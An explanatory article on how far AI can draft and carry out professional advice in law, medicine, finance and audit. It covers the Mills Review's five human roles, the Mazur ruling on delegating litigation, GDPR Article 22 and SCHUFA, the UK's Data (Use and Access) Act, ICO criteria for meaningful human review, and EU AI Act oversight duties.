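# Human oversight of AI in professional advice: which tasks can be automated and which need a professional's judgement

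## Professional advice and the AI tools that draft it

Professional advice is guidance that a trained person gives a client about the client's own affairs, such as whether to sue, which treatment to accept or how to draw a pension. Much of it is *regulated advice*, which only licensed or authorised people or firms may give, or which binds them to professional rules when they give it. The acts that the law reserves to them differ by profession and country. Lawyers, doctors, financial advisers and auditors now use AI systems to draft much of this work. The software counts as *decision support* as long as the professional still decides. Some systems go beyond decision support and also send the letter or file the claim.

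### The stages of a piece of advice

Giving professional advice involves six stages. The adviser collects the facts, finds the relevant rules or evidence, analyses the two together, recommends a course of action, communicates it to the client, and then acts on it or helps the client to act. AI is now used at each stage, but rarely at all six for the same client, so it is useful to consider each stage separately.

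For example, a 58-year-old client in the United Kingdom might ask an adviser whether to merge two old workplace pensions. The adviser records her income, debts, health and plans in a document called a fact-find, reads the terms of both schemes and compares what she would have with each option. The adviser then recommends one, explains the recommendation in a suitability letter and arranges any transfer. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) reviewed such work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The simplest uses of AI he lists for advisers are summarising fact-finds and drafting suitability letters. In a more advanced use, the system compares products across the whole market and recommends one, while the adviser directs it and signs off.

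Suppose the smaller pension carries a guaranteed income that she would lose by moving it. Software can find the clause and estimate what the guarantee is worth. Deciding whether she should give it up, when her husband is ill and she has a mortgage to clear, takes *professional judgement*, which means choosing between defensible options in light of a client's circumstances when no fixed procedure settles the choice. If nobody asked about her husband, the letter will not account for his illness, however thorough the analysis.

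Software already goes further in debt claims in England and Wales. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had licensed to provide legal services purely through AI. The firm recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Clients upload their invoices and contracts, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, and the system generates the documents, handles the correspondence and guides them through the claim. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice* reported 2025 prices of £2 for a "polite chaser", £7.50 for a letter before action (the formal warning that the creditor will sue) and £50 for the claim form and accompanying particulars. The firm deliberately prevented the system from proposing case law, which the SRA regards as a high-risk area for language models. The system also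 takes no step without the client's approval.

The Law Gazette reported how one such claim ended in June 2026. A freelancer who had done human-resources work for a hospitality business used the system to write the early letters, issue proceedings and answer the defendant's counterclaim. Shortly before the trial, the firm instructed a barrister to argue her case. After a three-hour hearing with counsel on both sides, the county court at Wandsworth awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. One win does not show how often the drafting is good enough, and the firm's own totals, more than 600 claims started and £500,000 recovered, do not give a success rate.

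### What the tools are and why they err

Most of these systems are built on a *large language model*, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage, and then train further on people's ratings of its answers. It writes a letter by predicting one fragment after another. An *agent* is a language model with tools attached, such as a web browser or a firm's client database. It chooses a step towards a goal, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next step. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's description of its September 2026 model of that name, lists among the model's abilities filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching on the web and drafting summaries in the user's email, which together make up most of an adviser's back-office work.

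AI models have improved quickly. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete unaided about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every three months, and stronger models have been released since. But succeeding half the time is far below what a client expects from a solicitor. Software is also easier to check than advice, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

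The remaining errors are a problem for advice because wrong answers read just like right ones. A *hallucination* is invented content, such as a non-existent court case, that an AI system presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training and grading. A model that cannot distinguish false statements from true ones will, statistically, produce some false ones. The usual tests make this worse by rewarding guesses. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 marks from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. If a wrong answer lost three marks, guessing would help only above 75% confidence, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to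 stop penalising uncertain answers.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two further explanations. The first is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof has limited bearing on a firm's work, because it covers all inputs at once and sets no minimum error rate for a particular task, such as writing debt letters. There is also some encouraging evidence that larger models carry a usable signal of their own uncertainty. A designer could use that signal for *escalation*, which means passing a case from the AI system to a professional when the case meets a stated condition.

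Besides inventing information, models may answer similar questions differently, Mills notes, which is hard to defend when a firm must show why it treated two customers differently. Mills adds that a model that did well in testing may do worse later as products and customers change.

### Why societies license advisers

Most people cannot tell good advice from bad when they receive it, and often still cannot years later. The pension client may discover at 75 that she should have kept the guarantee, or she may never discover it. Economists call such services credence goods, and a licence substitutes for the checks that buyers cannot make themselves. Clients also struggle to judge the protection that comes with advice. Mills commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults, in which only around two in five correctly identified what protection they would have when using a general-purpose AI tool for financial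 advice.

Errors can also be serious and hard to undo. A solicitor who misses the deadline for suing may permanently lose a client a good claim, and a doctor's mistake can kill a patient. Preventing such errors is much better than compensating for them, which is why regulators test advisers' competence before letting them practise.

Somebody also has to answer for errors. Where the law reserves an activity, it must be carried on by an *authorised person*, someone who is licensed to do it and answers for it. The regulator can discipline that person, and the client can claim against them. Software can't take on this responsibility because it has no licence to lose and no assets to pay a claim. When the SRA authorised Garfield, it therefore made named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and anything that goes wrong, and required the firm to carry a minimum level of insurance.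 A member of one of the focus groups that the FCA ran for Mills asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?"

Licensing limits who may advise, which tends to make advice expensive, and Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. Paul Philip, the chief executive of the SRA, defended the Garfield decision on the similar ground that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal services at all. Without AI to draft their claims, some of them would make no claim. This is a good argument for letting software do more of the work, but it does not weaken the case for accountability, because people who could not afford a lawyer before are no better able to check a lawyer's work now.

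### Performing, examining and answering

Law firms have long separated three roles: performing a task, checking the result and being responsible for it. A trainee drafts the contract, a senior solicitor reviews it, and the firm answers to the client. Replacing the trainee with software changes only who performs the task, but arguments about AI in the professions often fail to distinguish the three roles.

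Writing a document, checking it and being responsible for it can be separate roles. A paralegal may check every citation in a document without being responsible to the client for any of them. A senior manager at a bank may be responsible for thousands of automated loan decisions that nobody reviewed individually. Similarly, a solicitor can be fully responsible for a letter that no solicitor has seen. Someone who learns that AI wrote a letter therefore still doesn't know whether anyone checked it.

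The amount of professional examination also varies. In *case-by-case review*, a professional examines every output before it takes effect. In *sample review*, a professional examines only some outputs, before or after they take effect. In *full automation*, advice or action reaches the client without a professional examining that case, even if a professional remains answerable for the system.

The word "professional" matters in all of these. Garfield's client approves every step, but she cannot judge the quality of the drafting, so her approval authorises the letter without doing much to test it. The SRA relied on the firm's own checks, supervision and monitoring to ensure quality, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.

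Having a professional in the process also helps little if they have no clear job. Mills argues that firms must settle what the professional should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge. Otherwise, an overloaded reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong.

### The Mills Review's five roles

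There are many arrangements between a professional who uses AI to summarise a file and a system that runs on its own. The Mills Review sorts them into five roles for the human, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The Review does not make rules. The FCA web page published with it on 6 July, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), lists seven recommendations for the regulator's Board to consider. The examples below are the Review's own.

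| Human role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI is mainly a tool for understanding, analysing or completing a defined task | An adviser uses AI to summarise a fact-find |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | An analyst and an AI system develop an investment thesis in turns |
| Consultant | AI compares options, recommends actions or prepares decisions, and the person gives guidance | AI compares products across the market and recommends one; the adviser directs and signs off |
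| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises key steps | An agent switches savings accounts; the customer authorises each step |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within preset boundaries, and the person monitors | An agent manages balances and bill payments; the customer monitors |

The term "consultant" is the most confusing. At this level, the AI system leads the work and consults the human. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, includes a scale on which the term means nearly the opposite: the AI is the consultant and does substantial work only when a human calls on it. The Mills Review is also slightly inconsistent, because the human gives guidance at this level in its definition but decides in its executive summary. The difference is large for a licensed adviser, because someone can offer preferences along the way without deciding anything.

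Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with an agent that is writing a report. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should look like, but it asks an approver only to accept or reject a format it has already chosen. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers can lose interest and fall into "meaningless rubber stamping", and they recommend the approver level for work with many small, low-stakes decisions. For expert work where mistakes are costly or carry legal consequences, they think the operator level fits well. They support their case with worked scenarios, not experiments, but a firm can test the concern about approvers on its own staff.

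They also argue, more usefully for a firm, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A firm can buy the most capable model on the market and still require it to stop before every action. Many firms have done something like this. Mills found that people mostly remained operators or collaborators in the first deployments in retail finance. More than half of the firms in one industry survey were piloting or deploying agents, though most of these were limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

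The scale does not distinguish the professional from the client, which is a gap when it is applied to professional advice. The human is the adviser in the consultant example but the customer in the approver example. Garfield involves both a client, who is an approver, and solicitors, who supervise and monitor the system and may be closer to observers, depending on how many documents they read.

A person's place on the scale also does not determine who is accountable for the result. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals personally accountable for their part of a financial firm, the same manager remains responsible whether staff operate the system or only observe it. Mills judges that the regime works well up to the consultant level. It is harder to apply when people only approve, and harder still when they only observe, because a manager may then struggle to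 show that anyone had meaningful control.

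## Check which acts the law reserves to licensed people

Before deciding what to automate, a firm has to find out which parts of its work the law keeps for licensed people. A *reserved activity* is an act that only authorised people may lawfully carry out, such as conducting litigation in England and Wales. Other licensing rules protect only a title, so anyone may do the work provided they do not call themselves a doctor or a solicitor. Others require a licensed person to sign a document, even if unlicensed staff prepared most of it. Software can do all of the work behind a protected title, and everything up to a required signature. Where the law reserves the act itself, the firm faces the much harder question of who is carrying it out when a machine performs the steps.

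| Profession | What only licensed people or firms may do | What the rule attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Law, England and Wales | Carry on six activities, including the conduct of litigation | The act, plus the title "solicitor" |
| Law, United States | Practise law, as each state defines it | The act |
| Medicine, United Kingdom | Prescribe prescription-only medicines; use the title of registered doctor | The act and a signature for prescribing; only the title for diagnosis |
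| Medicine, United States | Diagnose, treat and prescribe, as each state defines these | The act |
| Financial advice, United Kingdom | Make personal recommendations about investments by way of business | The act |
| Company audit, United Kingdom | Sign the audit report | The signature |

### How four professions draw the line

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain work for licensed people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain legal documents (mainly about land), probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Legal advice is not on the list, as the Court of Appeal noted in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026), the leading case on delegation. A chatbot or a neighbour can therefore lawfully tell a tenant whether her eviction notice is valid. A solicitor who gives the same advice must follow professional rules, which also cover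 unreserved work.

American law applies to software much more readily. Each state bans the *unauthorised practice of law*, which usually includes advice about a particular person's legal position. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, which asked users questions and filled in wills and leases, was practising law without a licence. Within months, the Texas legislature amended the statute to exempt such programs if they state conspicuously that they do not replace a lawyer's advice. In 2007 a federal appeals court applying California law held that the company behind a bankruptcy website had practised law because its software chose which legal exemptions each user should claim.

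In a 2015 dispute about overtime pay, another federal appeals court, in New York, started instead from what a machine can do. It said that a lawyer sorting documents is not practising law if a machine could do all of the same work. Taken literally, that test would mean that fewer tasks counted as practising law every time software improved.

The UK and US differ on medicine in the same way. The UK's Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor, but someone who makes no such pretence may offer an opinion on a rash. Prescribing is restricted, because a pharmacist normally needs a signed prescription from a doctor, or from another practitioner with prescribing rights, before supplying a prescription-only medicine. New York defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosis as well as prescribing, so an unlicensed person who names a patient's disease there risks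 prosecution. Diagnostic software may also need approval as a medical device in both countries, but that rule concerns product safety and applies even when a doctor uses the software. Utah has let software renew some prescriptions, though only in pilots that relax its ordinary rules.

In UK finance, the rule covers recommendations. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options. Explaining to the 58-year-old client how pension guarantees work is guidance, but telling her to give hers up is advice, even if nobody signs the letter and the author has no professional title. Since a recent reform, authorised firms may also offer *targeted support*, a less personal service than full advice, in which they recommend a course of action to a group of customers with common characteristics.

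In auditing, the law comes closest to reserving only the signature. When a firm audits a UK company, a named individual, the senior statutory auditor, must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. Trainees and unqualified staff have always done much of the testing behind the report, and software can do it too. But the signatory vouches for having enough evidence to support the opinion, and auditing standards govern how the team collects it. In the United States, the firm signs the report on a listed company and names the responsible partner in a separate public filing.

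### The facts and rulings in *Mazur*

In *Mazur*, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay fees of more than £50,000 to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, which hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers, drafted the claim form, submitted it through the courts' online system and signed the particulars of claim. He had no practising certificate and had not worked as a solicitor since his suspension in 2008. The SRA allowed the firm to employ him on condition that a solicitor, Robert Ashall, supervised him. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves throughout, noticed that he had no certificate and argued that he was conducting litigation illegally.

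One judge halted the claim in May 2024. Another let it resume that December, relying on a letter in which the SRA said that employees of an authorised firm could do reserved work. On 16 September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that the letter was wrong. He ruled that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued for this reading, and so had the SRA, which had reversed the position in its letter.

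The ruling alarmed much of the profession. Carrying on a reserved activity without entitlement is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the person did not know and could not reasonably have known that they were committing it. Debt recovery firms, personal injury practices and law centres (charities that give free legal help) had relied on unauthorised staff for decades. In a law centre, one solicitor might supervise up to five caseworkers. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not individually authorised to litigate, obtained permission to appeal even though it had not been a party to the case.

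On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. CILEX's chief executive, Jennifer Coupland (2026), confirmed in the May article *Mazur* that there will be no further appeal.

### Performing a task and carrying on litigation

The reversal depended on the difference between two phrases. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, held that "the conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim, while "carry on" refers to directing, controlling and being responsible for them. A clerk who files a claim for a solicitor therefore commits no offence, because the offence is carrying on litigation without entitlement, and it is the solicitor who carries it on.

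The other side's case weakened during the hearing. The Law Society at first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before an unauthorised colleague issues it, even when a deadline is about to expire and nobody can reach the solicitor. The SRA then accepted an exception for simple debt claims, if clerks followed rigorous systems with detailed flow charts setting out what to do, what to consider and when to ask for help. Some claims would therefore go out in a solicitor's name without the solicitor knowing in advance. The Law Society adopted the exception. CILEX replied, with some force, that this conceded the argument, because if a clerk can lawfully issue a claim that no solicitor has seen, doing the act cannot by itself be the offence.

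Birss relied mainly on history. In an 1883 case, law stationers had lodged wills and collected grants of probate at the probate registry for solicitors, work that statute reserved to qualified people. The House of Lords held that the stationers had done nothing wrong, because a real solicitor was carrying on the business in each case. Solicitors delegated to clerks throughout the following century. Birss reasoned that Parliament must have known this when it passed the 2007 Act, and nothing in the preparatory papers suggests that it wanted to criminalise the clerks' work.

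Birss's ruling is now the law, but there is a respectable argument against it. The Act expressly exempts supervised staff who do probate work or prepare reserved documents, but not supervised staff who conduct litigation. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, thought this decisive. Birss accepted that the omission could count against his reading. His answer, which is not especially satisfying, was that each reserved activity has its own history, so the drafting for one is an unsafe guide to another.

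A solicitor who delegates must still put proper direction, supervision and control in place, and the court left the details to the regulators. In some cases the solicitor should approve each step beforehand. In routine cases, Birss said, it may be enough to hold regular meetings with the unauthorised person and sample their work. Ashall, for example, spoke to Middleton regularly about individual cases and met him every month to discuss his work. The court had no doubt that Ashall was the one carrying on the litigation.

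The solicitor must also take responsibility in practice. CILEX conceded that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical would not be taking responsibility for claims issued in the meantime, although one on a week's holiday could be. Lady Justice Andrews said the test is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If so, the solicitor may have to pay heavily for that person's conduct. In a 1940 case the House of Lords ordered a solicitor to pay the other side's costs personally because of how his managing clerk had run a case, even though the solicitor had been away from the office for weeks at a time.

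### The seven tasks that are probably not reserved

The court declined to draw up a full list of what counts as conducting litigation. It did identify seven tasks that are unlikely to count:

- work done before litigation starts
- giving legal advice in connection with court proceedings
- corresponding with the opposing party for a client
- gathering evidence
- instructing and liaising with experts and barristers
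- signing a statement of truth (a formal declaration that the facts in a document are true) for a statement of case
- signing any other document that the court rules allow a legal representative to sign

These came from a longer list supplied by the Law Society. Birss chose the items that nobody had challenged or debated, so a later court could revisit one after hearing proper argument. It is still unsettled whether preparing witness statements is reserved. Two High Court judges have treated it as reserved, but a third decision goes the other way. Glassey (2026), in *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks*, suggests that this uncertainty now matters less to firms that supervise their staff properly, since supervised staff may do the task whether or not the law reserves it.

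Most of what language models do in a dispute is advising, drafting letters and organising evidence, all of which probably falls outside the reserved conduct of litigation. The Law Society's practice note for solicitors, *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, describes a small core of reserved work, made up of formal steps such as issuing, filing and serving applications and statements of case. Many disputes end before reaching those steps. Philip Young, the founder of the AI law firm Garfield, told Legal Futures for *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution short of litigation. Garfield's AI would not need a licence for its work on those debts.

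### Does the reasoning extend to AI?

The Court of Appeal did not mention AI, and all the arguments it heard were about clerks. The case for extending the ruling to AI starts from the solicitor's continuing responsibility for the work. If carrying on litigation means directing it and taking responsibility for it, then it should matter little whether a person or a program fills in the form. A solicitor who may let a clerk issue routine debt claims and check a sample of them could let a program issue them under equally careful arrangements. The SRA's own example supports this argument, since a flow chart that specifies every step and every occasion for asking a supervisor is already close to being a program.

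Young made a simpler argument in October 2025, when the High Court's stricter ruling still stood. He said Garfield's software cannot conduct litigation because it is not a "person" under the Act. He has an obvious commercial interest in the point, though he is right that nobody could prosecute a program. But if that were the whole answer, a company with no lawyers could run lawsuits for the public as long as software carried out the steps. Some person or company must be conducting the litigation, and the useful question is which one. Young gave a much better answer when he said that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out.

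The objection to extending *Mazur* to software is that the scheme of delegation concerns people. Birss inferred Parliament's intention from its familiarity with solicitors' use of clerks, but in 2007 Parliament knew nothing of language models. The safeguards that apply to clerks also have no equivalent for software. The SRA's rules cover employees of an authorised firm, and a separate power over the employment of suspended solicitors let the SRA set conditions on Middleton's job. A clerk who takes over a case from the solicitor commits an offence, and the threat of prosecution deters people but not programs. Even the 1883 case partly supports the objection, because one of the judges, Lord Blackburn, said that a solicitor cannot delegate when giving the client his own skill and judgement.

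This objection shows that *Mazur* does not settle the matter, but it is less serious than it first appears. If software cannot be a solicitor's agent because only people can be agents, then it is a tool, like the online portal through which Middleton filed the claim. What a solicitor does with a tool is the solicitor's own act. So whether the software is an agent or a tool, the solicitor is carrying on the litigation, provided that the solicitor really controls it.

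The risk lies in that proviso. Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology consultancy, imagines a system that picks the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing while a named solicitor gives it only nominal review. He asks whether that solicitor is conducting the litigation or merely taking the blame. *Mazur* suggests that a solicitor who never examines what the system decides is in much the same position as the one on a year's sabbatical, even if he is at his desk every day.

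In late November 2025, the Law Society told members that the use of AI to make key decisions in a case "remains unresolved" and that nobody could be certain how a court would rule, as reported in Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. It asked the regulator for urgent guidance so that uncertainty would not put solicitors off exploring useful applications. It has separately asked for clear guidance on using AI to prepare court documents, according to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*.

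The SRA rewrote its supervision guidance in June 2026, after the appeal. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that firms may use AI tools to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work produced. This supports the argument from retained responsibility. It does not fully answer the Law Society's question, which was about AI that makes the key decisions in a case rather than AI that helps someone supervise.

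The SRA's statements about people still give firms some guidance. The regulator warned that it may act where an unauthorised individual makes substantive decisions, sets strategy or deals with courts and opponents as though responsible for the case. A cautious firm would apply the same list to its software. Letting a system issue undisputed debt claims looks defensible if it follows a solicitor's written rules and escalates anything unusual, but letting it decide whether to accept a settlement offer does not.

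### Tools with no licensed person behind them

*Mazur* helps only where an authorised individual can take responsibility. People may conduct their own litigation in England and Wales, but they cannot hand that right to someone else. In the 2018 case *Ndole*, an unauthorised company served a claim form for a client that had no solicitor. The Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful because the company had taken responsibility for service, whereas a postal worker delivering the same envelope performs a purely mechanical task. By the same logic, a chatbot that explains a claim form to someone who then files it herself should cause no legal difficulty. An AI agent that files and serves the claim for her looks much more like the company in *Ndole*, and the legal risk would fall on whoever supplies it.

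Financial regulation has a wider gap. The FCA regulates by activity, so a business needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, by way of business, which means continuously and for commercial purposes. The test is the same whether or not the business uses AI, so a firm that advises through software needs the same permission as one that employs advisers. According to Mills, however, general-purpose chatbots can shape people's understanding and decisions without their developers clearly carrying on a regulated activity. A chatbot might compare two pensions for a user, for example, but its developer sells access to a program with many other uses.

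Suppose the pension client types her age, her income, the terms of both schemes and her husband's illness into a general-purpose AI tool. The reply may fit her circumstances more closely than any targeted support a regulated firm could offer, and she will probably experience it as advice. If it is wrong, however, she will not have the formal routes to redress that come with regulated advice. The Mills Review found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, though actual use is lower so far. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that 16% of people in the accompanying survey used AI to help with personal finance, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information.

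Regulated firms complain that they are not allowed to offer the same personal support, while unregulated platforms can have similar influence without the same duties. Mills also worries about paid placement and referral deals, which could become established before regulators adapt. Such deals would change a developer's legal position as well as its incentives, since a developer paid to steer savers to a particular provider would find it harder to deny being in the business of advising or arranging.

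*Mazur* may complicate the position in financial law, which also forbids people to "carry on" a regulated activity without authorisation. Birss remarked in passing that the words might require some element of control or management there too, though nobody had argued the point before him. A developer could rely on this remark and say that it never directs any individual recommendation. The obvious reply is that the developer designed, trained and sold the system that makes every recommendation.

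The first of Mills's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt" this boundary. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the FCA would review the boundary within three to six months, including the scale and effect of general-purpose chatbots outside it. Six months from publication on 6 July 2026 is early January 2027. The FCA would also monitor the market and consider how it could intervene as risks emerge. It might ask the government to strengthen its powers over critical suppliers to the financial sector and over "designated activities", for which regulators can set rules without requiring everyone who does them to hold a licence. The "designated activities" power seems well suited to chatbots, because few people think the developer of a general-purpose model should have to qualify as a financial adviser.

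Mills also wants to loosen the boundary for regulated firms eventually. He suggests that if models become more capable and make fewer errors, the FCA could let firms use AI to give more individual help than targeted support now allows. The FCA has separately promised to publish a paper by the end of 2026 on good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, but that is a different subject from whether chatbot developers need authorisation.

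American states have started to pass laws specifically on chatbots, and these follow the old division between protecting professional titles and reserving acts to licensed people. A California law in force since January 2026 protects titles by barring developers from using words or design features that imply a chatbot's health advice comes from a licensed person. Illinois restricted the act of providing therapy in August 2025, with a statute that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may still use the software for administrative work.

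New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, covers a long list of licensed professions, including law and medicine. The bill would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused by a substantive answer that would count as unlicensed practice if a person had given it. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Texas took nearly the opposite approach in 1999, deciding that a conspicuous disclaimer was enough.

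## Check whether the law requires a person to decide each case

A firm that may lawfully give a task to software may still have to involve a person before the result reaches the client. Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts decisions about people made solely by machines. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain high-risk systems, and some American states allow only licensed clinicians to make particular decisions, such as refusing to pay for treatment. These requirements are separate from licensing rules, and a firm must meet both. For example, checking a sample of a clerk's work may be enough supervision under *Mazur*, but it does not make the unchecked cases human decisions.

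### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. A firm may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A firm may base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

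Much professional advice falls outside the article because the adviser only makes a recommendation, which the client can reject. When software drafts a letter telling the pension client to keep her guarantee, nobody has yet decided anything about her. The article matters more when a firm uses software to reject an insurance claim or move a patient to the end of a waiting list.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed much of an apparent loophole created by the word "solely", which seemed to let companies avoid the rule if one produced a score and another had an employee act on it. In that case, C-634/21, a woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also said that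 only the lenders made decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

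The same reasoning applies to professionals who write reports for others to act on. If a clinic's software rates applicants for life insurance and the insurer turns down everyone rated high-risk, the clinic has probably taken an automated decision, even though it sees its role as advisory and the insurer signs the refusal. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so the clinic's best protection is to have a doctor decide each rating. The clinic can also ask the insurer how often it departs from the ratings.

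### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, explains that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

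A UK firm may now let software alone make a significant decision about someone on almost any lawful ground, including the firm's own legitimate interests, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, notes that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to add a person to the process just to avoid it; that reason no longer applies to most data.

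The restriction remains for *special category data*, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A firm may not automate a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. This covers most of what a doctor, a life insurer or a personal injury solicitor would want to automate. It can also apply to firms that do not think of themselves as handling medical data. The pension client's fact-find records her health and her husband's illness, so a firm that gave a language model the whole file and let it decide whether to take her on would struggle to prove that those details did not affect the decision.

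British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it, because it came after the UK's transition out of the EU ended. Under the 2025 Act, which addresses the same worry, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

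### What the UK regulator counts as meaningful involvement

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" but does not define "meaningful". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, the ICO gives five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
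- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still automated decision-making. That is lawful in the UK for ordinary data if the firm gives the people affected the four safeguards, but it is a serious problem if the files contain health data and no condition applies.

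A firm also cannot make up for the lack of a reviewer by offering an appeal. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes human *involvement* while the decision is being made from human *intervention*, a review the person can request afterwards. Only involvement takes a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions. A bank that raises or refuses credit limits automatically, and looks at a case only when the customer complains, is making solely automated decisions.

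Under older European guidance, which Shoosmiths cites, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". Shoosmiths also describes a recent Austrian ruling in which the court looked at how the organisation ran its process. Factors that counted against a finding that the processing was "solely" automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, scrutinising results routinely, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned.

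The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code is due to follow, and courts will have to take it into account. Until then, the five criteria are the regulator's interpretation of the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

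Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

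Neither article requires a person to approve each output, except for a two-person check for some biometric identification. A life insurer might satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who monitor its pricing system and can halt it. An applicant whom the system refused could still have a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, interpret the Act's list of high-risk uses. The classifications below apply the Act and the draft guidelines to professional work.

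| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a consumer who wants a mortgage | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Assessing risk or setting premiums for life or health insurance | Yes | The Act lists both |
| Checking whether a financial product suits a customer | No | It is not a credit assessment, provided it does not feed into one |
| Handling health insurance claims | No | It is separate from assessing risk and setting premiums |
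| Drafting court documents for a party | No | The party's lawyer does not act for the court |
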